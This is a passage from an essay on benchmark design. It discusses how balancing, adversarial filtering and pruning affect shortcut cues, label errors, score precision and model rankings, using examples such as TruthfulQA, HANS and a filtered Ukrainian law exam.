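Schwartz and Stanovsky also object that many associations are worth learning. An elephant is taller than a zebra, and people are usually happy to receive a gift. Readers rely on such assumptions when a text leaves something out. In 2022, the sensible default answer to "who is the president of the U.S.?" was Joe Biden, but the right answer was Donald Trump if the context was 2019, or Josiah Bartlet if the context was the first season of *The West Wing*. A model trained on data that balanced out the default answer would lack an assumption that competent readers have.

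Gardner and colleagues hold that no single feature should inform the label, since a model that answers from what is usually true hasn't shown that it would notice a context that changes the answer. Whether a designer should follow this view depends on what the test is for. A test of whether a model knows the usual sizes of animals needs ordinary elephants and zebras. A test of whether it reads carefully also needs items that reverse the usual answer, such as a toy elephant next to a live zebra. The text has to mention the toy, because otherwise the reversed answer would be wrong. The test's purpose also matters in an example from Brown and colleagues, a question about how tall a refrigerator is, which a model can answer from memorised dimensions. That is fine in a test of common sense but not in a test of whether the model can use a video.

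Negation is harder to classify because it changes the meaning of the sentence. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate such cues from irrelevant ones with two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that an item's label would change if something else replaced the feature.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an item with a different label would produce the label in question.

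A director's name in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency. "Not" often scores high on necessity but low on sufficiency. For example, "The differential will not grow" contradicts a premise that the differential compounds to a hefty sum, but removing "not" removes the contradiction. Joshi and colleagues conclude that a model should use the word, but never on its own.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows that natural language would almost never have single-feature balance, even if nobody introduced a bias. He imagines short restaurant reviews made of a food, a verb and an adjective. A share β₊ of the positive reviews have a plain verb and a positive adjective ("was delicious"), and the others negate a negative one ("wasn't disappointing"). Among the negative reviews, a share β₋ have a plain verb ("was disappointing"), and the others negate a positive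 adjective ("wasn't delicious"). Two conditions follow:

Negation is balanced if β₊ = β₋

Adjectives are balanced if β₊ = 1 − β₋

Both conditions hold only if β₊ and β₋ are 1/2, so half of the positive reviews would have to say something like "the pizza wasn't disappointing". Otherwise, negation or the choice of adjective will predict the label.

The name of a food can predict whether a review is positive if reviewers happen to like pizza and dislike sushi, but swapping one food for the other doesn't change the review's sentiment. Eisenstein recommends concentrating on cues like this, which predict the label but don't affect it. Counting cannot identify them, so the designer needs to understand the task. The characters' names in a logic puzzle are an obvious example, and they can be balanced without losing any meaning.

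Items can still depend on "not" after balancing, because if the word is equally common under both labels, a model has to work out what it does in each item. Deleting items is riskier because it can remove a word altogether, as with "nobody" in SNLI. In TruthfulQA, a denial is often the right reply to a misconception, but Namjoo and colleagues argue that a general test of truthfulness should not leak so much information this way, whatever the reason. The case for balancing is stronger in inference data written by crowd workers. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), negation is correlated with contradiction in such data but not in text produced under more natural conditions, which would make the correlation mostly a product of the workers' habits.

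### Scores that no longer match ordinary use

A test in which half of the positive reviews say "wasn't disappointing" is a poor guide to accuracy on real reviews. Joshi and colleagues measured how far apart two such scores can be. They used HANS, a set of inference items in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, whether or not the hypothesis follows. Word overlap therefore gives nothing away. They compared it with ordinary MultiNLI items in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words appear in the premise. These are the accuracies on items where the hypothesis does not follow:

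| | HANS | MultiNLI items with high overlap |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 12.9% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa | 56.2% | 93.6% |

The HANS results alone suggest that both models rely mostly on word overlap, but the models may have failed on some items because the constructions, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", are rare in MultiNLI. Either way, the HANS score would have predicted performance on ordinary items very poorly.

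A designer can report both kinds of score from the same results. The first step is to divide the items into groups, for instance by whether the cue points to the right answer, and to publish the accuracy in each group. Anyone can then calculate a score for a particular use:

score = Σ w_g · a_g

Here a_g is the accuracy in group g and w_g is that group's share of the items in the intended use. Suppose the cue is right in 90% of ordinary cases, and two models have these accuracies:

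| | Cue right | Cue wrong | Balanced test | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 65% | 80% | 92% |
| Model B | 88% | 76% | 82% | 86.8% |

Model B is better on the balanced test but worse in ordinary use, so A is the better choice for sorting typical reviews. A researcher who wants to know which model depends less on the cue can compare the first two columns, where B has the smaller gap.

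Statisticians call this kind of reweighting post-stratification. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) uses it after rewriting prompts in different writing styles. Rewriting succeeds more often on easy questions, so they would otherwise be overrepresented in the test. The paper groups questions by their average score across the models tested, then weights each group by its share of the original dataset. Designers could apply the same correction after deleting items.

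Reweighting can leave the ranking of models unchanged. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) rescored 15 models on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, with three sets of weights. One weighted all subjects equally, one weighted them by their number of questions, and one doubled the weight of 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The scores changed, but the models stayed in the same order. But these weights are fairly similar, and a subject is not a cue that some models exploit more than others. Weights matter far more in SOCRATES, where year questions dominate the overall score.

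Reweighting cannot restore a group that has no items left, so it is safer to publish a balanced subset alongside the full test than to replace the full test. Similarly, Brown and colleagues released their filtered version of VSI-Bench as a separate test because the filters had changed the mix of question types. *Roses Are Red, Violets Are Blue... but Should Vqa Expect Them To?* (2020) instead leaves the skew in GQA, the partly balanced set of questions about photographs, and separates questions with frequent answers from questions with rare ones.

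### Filters that penalise the selecting model

Adversarial filtering can also make comparisons unfair. Suppose models A and B each answer 900 of 1,000 items correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. A filter based on A deletes 800 of the items that A gets right. Of the 200 that remain, A gets 100 right, or 50%. B still gets about 90% right, although the two models were equally accurate on the full set. Real models share many of their mistakes, so the gap between them should be smaller.

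Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the effect of adversarial filtering with 18 models and four datasets. They adapted AFLite so that its classifiers learned only from training items, then deleted the test items that these classifiers easily got right. They used each model in turn to filter the test items and scored all 18 on every filtered set.

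The scored models were trained separately from the models used for selection. Even so, a scored model nearly always fell in the ranking, often by several places, when it and the selecting model were built on the same pretrained model. The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at the bottom, and no model rose. The disadvantage therefore extends to other systems built on the same pretrained model.

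The ranking of the other models also depended on which model selected the items. Most of the 18 models scored 80% to 90% on the full MultiNLI set, but after filtering with the strongest model, they all scored between about 35% and 45%. Adjacent models in the ranking were then 0.6 points apart on average, so a few items can change the order. On the two multiple-choice datasets, scores fell less and stronger models still tended to rank higher.

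Phang and colleagues don't reject filtering. The filtered sets were harder for nearly all the models, not just for those related to the selecting model, and some instability is expected when only hard items remain. The researchers suggest that combining several selecting models might spread the disadvantage more evenly, though it would take more computing. They also looked at ANLI, whose inference items people wrote to fool a particular model. RoBERTa, the target in the second and third rounds, scored well below chance on those items, while most other models scored around chance. A model's score is therefore a poor measure of a test's difficulty if that model filtered the items or people wrote them to fool it.

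### Wrong labels among the surviving items

When a capable model gives the true answer to a mislabelled item, the answer is marked wrong, so a filter will tend to keep the item. If 20 of the 1,000 items in the example above had wrong labels and all of them survived, their share would rise from 2% to 10%. A perfect model could then score no more than 90%.

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) provide evidence in *Dataset Cartography* that hard items contain more errors. They trained RoBERTa on a dataset and recorded the probability it gave to each item's official label after each pass through the data. The average of these probabilities is the model's confidence in the label. Items with consistently low confidence are "hard to learn".

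To see what wrong labels look like on this measure, the researchers deliberately reversed the labels of 1% of the training items in WinoGrande, choosing ones that had been easy. After retraining, the confidence for these items dropped. A simple classifier learned to recognise the reversed items from confidence alone, and the researchers then applied it to the original data. Two of them relabelled a sample of items without seeing the official labels or the classifier's verdicts:

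| | Flagged items that were mislabelled or ambiguous | Unflagged items that were mislabelled or ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 67% | 13% |
| SNLI | 76% | 4% |

The paper describes samples of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged items per dataset, but it also reports that the classifier flagged only 31 items in WinoGrande, so the figure of 50 flagged items is uncertain. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) also describes hard-to-learn items as often mislabelled.

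These were training items, but Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern in test data. Five people had labelled each test item in SNLI and MultiNLI, and an item was included if at least three chose the same label. The stronger the model used to filter the items, the less the annotators had agreed on those that remained. Items deleted in the first round had consistently high agreement. Low agreement can mean that an item is mislabelled, but also that it is ambiguous or difficult.

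Hard items can also be useful. RoBERTa did slightly better on the original Winograd schemas after training on the hardest third of WinoGrande than after training on a random third (87.2% versus 85.6%). Deleting every hard item would therefore be a mistake. A designer can instead have more people label the items that survive a filter, and drop or correct those with a wrong answer. For items on which careful readers still disagree, Phang and colleagues suggest asking models to predict the distribution of people's answers.

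Filters based on named features have a related weakness. If someone swapped the true and false answers in a TruthfulQA pair by mistake, the cue would seem to point to the wrong answer, and Audit-Prune, the algorithm of Namjoo and colleagues, would tend to keep the pair as a counterexample. People have checked TruthfulQA's answers, which limits the danger, but a designer who uses the method on rougher data should recheck the pairs it keeps.

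### Fewer items and less precise scores

Deleting items also makes scores less precise. If a model's accuracy is p on a test of n independent items, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

Cutting TruthfulQA from 790 pairs to 476 raises the standard error at 50% accuracy from 1.8 to 2.3 percentage points. The 95% margin of error, about two standard errors either way, grows from 3.5 to 4.5 points.

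When two models take the same test, only the items that exactly one of them gets right can separate them. If d is the share of such items and the models' scores are close, the standard error of the difference is about √(d/n). With d at 20%, the figures in percentage points are:

| | 790 pairs | 476 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the difference | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Smallest difference that is significant at the 5% level | 3.1 | 4.0 |

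A lead of 3.5 points would be significant on the full test but not on the pruned one.

A larger test does not correct a bias, though. In the invented test with the word "not", one of two equally good reasoners scored eight points higher because it used the cue. Adding more items of the same kind would only make this false lead look more certain. Mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias, puts both kinds of error on the same scale. In the TruthfulQA example, pruning is worth the loss of precision if it removes a false difference of more than about 1.3 points, because 1.3² is roughly the increase in variance. If two models benefit equally from the cue, pruning has no false difference to remove and only makes the comparison noisier.

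The best remedy is to start with more items. Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend that dataset builders put their effort into large test sets instead of large training sets, partly for this reason. Adding items is easy with a generator but takes much more work when people write them, especially in mirrored groups. The mirrored fact-checking test built from FEVER has 956 items but only 239 groups. If a model gets credit only for complete groups and solves half of them, the standard error is 3.2 points, twice what 956 independent items would give.

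## Checking whether the shortcuts are gone

A test set can pass the audit its designer used to balance it and still give away answers to other models. A better check uses models and features that the designer did not use for balancing.

### A law exam filtered with one model

Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, ran such a check on 11,990 questions from Ukraine's exam for candidates for appeal-court judgeships. Each question has four options, one of them right. In a question about what a person under 14 may do independently, the right option is "perform minor everyday transactions" and a wrong one is "perform various everyday transactions". A reader who knows the civil code could choose between these two without seeing the question.

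Ovcharov filtered the questions with Claude Haiku 4.5. The model saw only each question's four options, in eight random orders, and had to pick one each time. Random guessing gets five or more of eight right only 2.7% of the time, so Ovcharov rejected every question that Haiku answered correctly at least five times. Haiku was right in all eight orders on 1,419 questions, compared with fewer than one expected from guessing.

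This left 8,128 questions. Without seeing the question, Haiku now scored 20.4%, below the chance level of 25%. But GPT-5.6, an outside model, scored 51.5% on the same options.

The filter found real leaks. On a sample of 200 rejected questions, eleven of the first twelve outside models scored between 52% and 79% from the options alone. Other models could usually use the same leaks as Haiku, but the filter could not find leaks that only a stronger model can use.

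### Separating position habits from content

Some models favour a particular slot, such as the first option, and this can raise or lower a score without any use of what the options say. Let q_j be how often a model picks slot j, and g_j how often the right answer is there. A model that ignored the content would score

habit score = Σ q_j · g_j

Llama 3.1 8B picked the first option in 92% of the filtered questions, and that option was correct in 29% of them. Its actual score was 29.2%, close to its habit score of 28.7%, which is the score expected from its position preferences alone. Without that comparison, the result would suggest a small leak, even though the model was hardly using the content of the options.

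A stricter test places the right answer in each of the four slots in turn. If a model ignores the content, its expected accuracy across the four runs averages exactly 25%, however strong its position bias, because its probabilities of choosing each slot add up to 1. Ovcharov ran this test with three models on 400 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 12.2% when the right answer came first and 65.0% when it came last, so its position bias was strong, but its average of 35.7% shows that it also used the content. GPT-5.6 averaged 50.2%. Amazon's Nova Pro averaged 27.1%, which is not clearly above chance.

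For the full set of 8,128 questions, Ovcharov tested eighteen outside models and subtracted each one's habit score. These are some of the results:

| Model | Score from options alone | Habit score | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | +10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | +8.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.4% | 24.3% | +3.1 |
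| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | +0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (selecting model) | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

Only the first four have a sizeable excess. The other fourteen outside models gained at most 3.1 points from the content, so a designer who checked the filtered exam with any one of them would probably have concluded that the shortcuts were gone.

The wording of the instructions explains little of this. GPT-5.6 scored between 46% and 52% under five different phrasings on the 400-question sample, and replacing the letters A to D with numbers or Cyrillic letters had little effect. Asking Sonnet to reason step by step raised its score significantly when it could see the question, but not when it saw only the options.

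### Surface cue or legal knowledge

The excess could come from an unidentified surface cue or from knowledge of which options state the law correctly. The obvious surface cues are weak. On the full set of questions, choosing the option with the most words scores 30.1%, and always choosing the first option scores 28.9%.

Exact legal wording is a somewhat better cue than Ovcharov suggests. A search of 280,059 editions of Ukrainian laws for the opening words of each option found exactly one of the four options in 19.6% of the questions, and that option was right 65.1% of the time. Ovcharov reports this as an accuracy of 12.8% (0.196 × 0.651), but that figure counts every other question as wrong. By the earlier formula for coverage and productivity, a model that guessed on the rest would score

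0.25 + 0.196 × (0.651 − 0.25) = 32.9%

This is still below Haiku's 38.3% on the full set. In a pilot of 199 questions, neither Haiku nor Sonnet was clearly better at picking right answers that quoted a law word for word, so quotation is at most part of the explanation.

The exam has been public since July 2024, so the models might also have memorized it. To test this, Ovcharov hid one wrong option from each question and asked models to reproduce it, because an invented wrong answer can't be derived from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, so both were probably trained on some of the questions. But when given only the options, they were no more accurate on the questions they seemed to have memorized than on the others. The samples are too small to rule out a modest effect.

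Legal knowledge is the more likely source of most of the excess, since the models that gain the most are strong ones and the wrong options often misstate the law. This is still an inference, because Ovcharov did not test how well lawyers do with the options alone.

A score of 51.5% without the question is a serious problem, whatever its source, if the exam is meant to test whether a model can apply the law to a question. It is less of a concern if the exam is meant to test knowledge of the law, because recognising a correct statement of the law is part of knowing it.

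### Wrong options that are true elsewhere

If a model can rule out wrong options because they misstate the law, a designer can replace them with correct statements. Ovcharov did this for 197 questions, using right answers to other questions in the same field, matched for type and length. Sonnet's score fell from 38.6% to 16.8% with the options alone, but only from 79.2% to 74.6% with the question included.

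A score well below chance is also a sign of a cue, because the model's favourite option is wrong more often than a random guess would be. With two options, a model that scored 16.8% could reach 83.2% by always reversing its choice. With four options, it can only rule out its favourite and guess among the other three, for an expected score of 83.2 / 3 = 27.7%. This is less than 3 points above chance, although Ovcharov calls the rewritten set as exploitable as the original. A classifier trained on such questions might gain more by learning what distinguishes the right option from the other three.

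Choosing replacements that resembled the question made the three wrong options similar to one another, so the right one stood out, and choosing ones that resembled the right answer reversed the pattern. Ovcharov found no rule that brought the score to chance. I-RAVEN's options could be balanced exactly because each one was a combination of a few known attributes, which is not true of sentences about law.

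If a model writes the wrong options, it may also be able to pick out the right answer without seeing the question. On 113 questions, Sonnet scored 38.1% from the options alone when it had written the wrong ones, compared with 27.4% for the human-written originals. The difference could be due to chance, but a designer can avoid the risk by using a generator from a model family that the test won't evaluate.

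### Options that only point back to the question

LEXam, a benchmark built from Swiss law exams, showed no leak from its answer options. Each of its 1,655 four-option questions contains a numbered list of statements, and the options are references such as "i and iii". GPT-5.6 and Sonnet both scored 22.8% from the options alone, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. With the questions, they scored 80.8% and 64.2%.

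The options contain no legal claims, so a model cannot pick one by recognising it as correct law. Ovcharov concludes that whether this kind of leak can occur depends on the format of the options, not the subject. The comparison covers only two benchmarks, but the mechanism is clear.

Ovcharov also calls LEXam immune by construction, which goes too far, because the pattern of references across the options can give away the answer. For example, if three of the four options include statement iii, the right one may be more likely to include it, much as a majority vote among the options solved RAVEN. A model not trained on such questions might not detect such a pattern.

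An experiment with videos shows how much an untrained probe can miss. Shin, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, took questions about short clips of everyday actions. They removed every question that the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly three times out of three without the video, shuffling the options each time. They filtered the training and test questions in the same way, then fine-tuned the model on the training questions with their videos:

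| | Filtered test, text only | Filtered test, with video | Differently written test, text only | Differently written test, with video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 19.3% | 49.1% | 21.3% | 61.1% |
| After fine-tuning | 49.8% | 89.6% | 38.3% | 61.1% |

The filtered test seemed free of shortcuts before the model was trained. After training, the model could answer half the questions without the video, so the wording of the options must still have contained cues. The filter had removed only the cues that the model already used, not those it could learn. On a second benchmark with differently written questions, the model's text-only score also rose, but its score with the video did not.

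### TruthfulQA and its repairs

TruthfulQA has gone through several rounds of repair. Its original multiple-choice version offered one true answer and several false ones, many of them paraphrases of each other. Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025) that two rules often find the true answer without the question:

- Eliminate any answer that implies another one, because only one answer can be right. If one option says that a song is about smoking weed and another says that it is about smoking marijuana, both must be wrong.
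- Choose the answer that differs most from the others.

By their analysis of 256 questions, the two rules together could reach 79.6%, compared with 22.4% for guessing. A language model applying the rules scored 66.6%.

The benchmark's developers responded with the two-option version, described in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025). They selected each false answer by hand to express the misconception and, where possible, to match the true answer in format and length. Neither of the old rules works with only two options.

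Evans, Chua and Lin also argue that models had not been exploiting the old flaw much, since nearly all of them scored higher on the new version. If the extra options had made the answer easier to guess, capable models should have done better on the old version. This is weak evidence, because random guessing scores 50% on average with the new version's two options and less than half that with the old version's five or six, so scores should rise on the new version whether or not models had exploited the flaw.

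Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to choose the right answer from the options alone. When a benchmark had no training set, they trained the model on a random half of the test and scored it on the other half. It reached 83% on the two-option TruthfulQA. The last column of the table gives Cohen's kappa (0 for guessing, 1 for a perfect score), calculated from their figures:

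| Benchmark | Chance | Score from options alone | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 0.91 |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 0.83 |
| TruthfulQA, two options | 50% | 83% | 0.66 |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 0.46 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 0.34 |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 0.27 |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 0.19 |

Two of these test sets are repaired versions of others in the table. GoldenSwag is a cleaned subset of HellaSwag. When given only the answer options, untrained models scored lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but trained models scored higher. MMLU-Pro extends MMLU from four options to ten, using wrong answers written by a language model. The extra options make blind guessing less likely to succeed, but they also make the right answer easier to pick out.

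Repairs can introduce other faults. Balepur and colleagues used language models to check repaired benchmarks for badly written questions. GoldenSwag had fewer questions with several right answers than HellaSwag (4%, down from 18%), but more whose options did not fit the question grammatically (79%, up from 68%). In MMLU-Pro, the share of questions with a right answer marked as wrong rose from 10% to 22%. In one of these questions, the right answer is "zero" and the added wrong answer, "does not change", means the same thing.

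Some of the fine-tuned result of 83% on TruthfulQA may reflect knowledge. By coincidence, the large models in Balepur and colleagues' study also answered 83% of its questions correctly from the options alone, without fine-tuning. After excluding the cases in which they had also guessed the missing question, 6% of the questions still had a shortcut. But a model that infers the question may also use a cue, and a fine-tuned model can learn patterns that other models don't use, so cues could contribute more than 6% to the fine-tuned result.

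The latest fix is a pruned set of 476 pairs, on which the six-feature audit scores close to chance. Namjoo and colleagues note that the small remaining difference from chance is still just detectable (p = 0.048). A stricter test would be to train Chandak and colleagues' classifier on half of the 476 pairs and score it on the rest, since that test would not be limited to the six features.

Other reduced versions of the benchmark need their own audit. Namjoo and colleagues audited 95 questions from a short version of TruthfulQA that other researchers had selected to reproduce models' scores on the full test. The AUC was 0.702, about the same as for a random sample. A subset chosen to reproduce the full test's scores will tend to reproduce its cues too.

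### Removing the options altogether

Chandak and colleagues propose removing the answer options. In their method, answer matching, the model answers the question in its own words, and a second model decides whether that answer means the same as the reference answer. On difficult mathematics problems, even a matching model with 1.7 billion parameters agreed almost perfectly with a rule-based checker (0.97 on Scott's pi, where 1 is perfect agreement). Multiple-choice results agreed with the checker much less (0.26), mostly because models picked right answers that they could not produce themselves.

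Answer matching removes every cue in the options, but many questions are too vague without their options. One example is a question that asks which of the following is true. After Chandak and colleagues removed questions that were vague or had several right answers, fewer than half remained, and a larger share of those concerned science and mathematics. Answer matching also doesn't remove cues in the question itself, such as the opening words that often gave away the answer in VQA, and it doesn't help with inference tests whose labels are fixed, such as "true" and "false".

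### Balancing words while unbalancing word pairs

A check limited to the features that the designer balanced can also miss damage to others. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, balanced thousands of words at once by giving each training item a weight instead of deleting any. If q_i is the weight of item i, they looked for weights such that, for every word and label,

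(total weight of items with the word and the label) / (total weight of items with the word) = 1 / (number of labels)

They used every word that occurred at least 100 times, which came to 3,866 words in SNLI. No set of weights met all the conditions, but the labels became more balanced on average in three of the four datasets. In MultiNLI, where words were already fairly balanced, the procedure made them less balanced.

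They then tested whether models fine-tuned on the reweighted data still relied on words. For each label, they took the 50 words with the highest z-scores and divided the test items that contained them into two groups, depending on whether the label was the usual one for the word. A model that ignores these associations should be equally accurate on both. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if its errors fell at random:

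| | SNLI | QNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average imbalance of words, before and after | 0.057, 0.040 | 0.042, 0.012 | 0.154, 0.047 |
| Average imbalance of word pairs, before and after | 0.059, 0.122 | 0.134, 0.173 | 0.215, 0.224 |
| Largest p-value of three runs, before and after | 2 × 10⁻²³, 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.05, 0.76 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, 1 × 10⁻⁵ |

The task in QNLI is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and in QQP it is to decide whether two questions are duplicates. On SNLI and QQP, the evidence of word bias became weaker but remained very strong. Pretraining cannot be the only cause of the bias, because small networks trained from scratch on the reweighted data were also biased.

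The second row suggests an explanation. The weights balanced single words but made pairs of adjacent words less balanced. In SNLI's training data, "nobody" appears in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 other items. Balancing the word would mean giving those 13 items two thirds of the total weight, so each would count about 364 times as much as a contradiction. Any phrase that happened to occur in them would then be strongly associated with their labels.

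A p-value does not measure how much a model relies on words, since it also depends on the number of test items. Items with unusual labels may also be harder, so even a model without any word bias could do worse on them. For example, SNLI's premises describe photographs, which rarely reveal what someone's favourite thing is, so "favorite" mostly goes with the label "neither". Serrano and colleagues suggest that items in which it has another label may be of lower quality. But the gap became less extreme on the same test items after reweighting, so the distribution of words in the training data probably caused part of it.

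### Filtered benchmarks that models soon solved

New models have repeatedly reached high scores on filtered benchmarks within a year or two. Schwartz and Stanovsky list six cases up to 2021:

| Benchmark | First baseline | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 59% | 86% |
| ReCoRD | 47% | 94% |
| DROP (F1 score) | 47 | 88 |
| HellaSwag | 47% | 93% |
| αNLI | 69% | 92% |
| WinoGrande | 79% | 90% |

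They describe this as an arms race in which designers filter more aggressively and larger models find subtler cues. But scores would also rise if the models had become better at reading or reasoning, and we cannot tell which happened from the final score alone.

Scores on partial input help to separate shortcuts from understanding, and the results differ between benchmarks. On HellaSwag, a small model can now reach 87% from the endings alone, so a score of 93% on the full questions is little evidence that a model understood the beginning of the passage. It also does not show that the model ignored the beginning.

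The Ukrainian exam allows a more precise estimate. On a sample of 400 filtered questions, GPT-5.6 scored 52.4% when it saw only the options and 95.8% when it also saw the questions, so its error rate fell from 47.6% to 4.2%. Even if all the remaining errors were on questions it had missed before, it answered 43.4 / 47.6 = 91% of those correctly once it could read them. The options in the filtered exam still give away many answers, but the model can use the question text to answer most of the questions it couldn't answer from the options alone.

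### A checklist before release

Brown and colleagues recommend auditing a benchmark before its release, on the assumption that if developers can exploit a cue, they will. The designer should publish the resulting scores even when they look bad, since readers need them as a baseline, as with the 57.1% that a bag-of-words model reached on mirrored logic items. The experiments on balancing suggest six checks:

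1. Test partial input on several outside models from different developers, including the strongest available, and train at least one of them on part of the test. Ovcharov also advises filtering with several models, at the cost of keeping fewer questions. Repeat the check when stronger models appear.
2. Audit a second family of features that played no part in the balancing. After balancing words, look at word pairs and lengths. After filtering with embeddings, count named features such as negations.
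3. Shuffle the options, or put the right answer in each slot in turn, and report how far each model exceeds the score that its position habit would earn.
4. Keep related items in the same fold when training a probe. This applies to mirrored items, both answers to a question, and all questions about the same room or text.
5. Compare the balanced set with many random subsets of the same size, both for leakage and for the ranking of models.
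6. Publish the list of items kept and deleted, along with the code that selected them. Ovcharov released the 8,128 accepted questions but had not saved the random orders or the number of hits per question, so nobody can repeat the selection exactly. Namjoo and colleagues provide a script that reproduces their 476 pairs.
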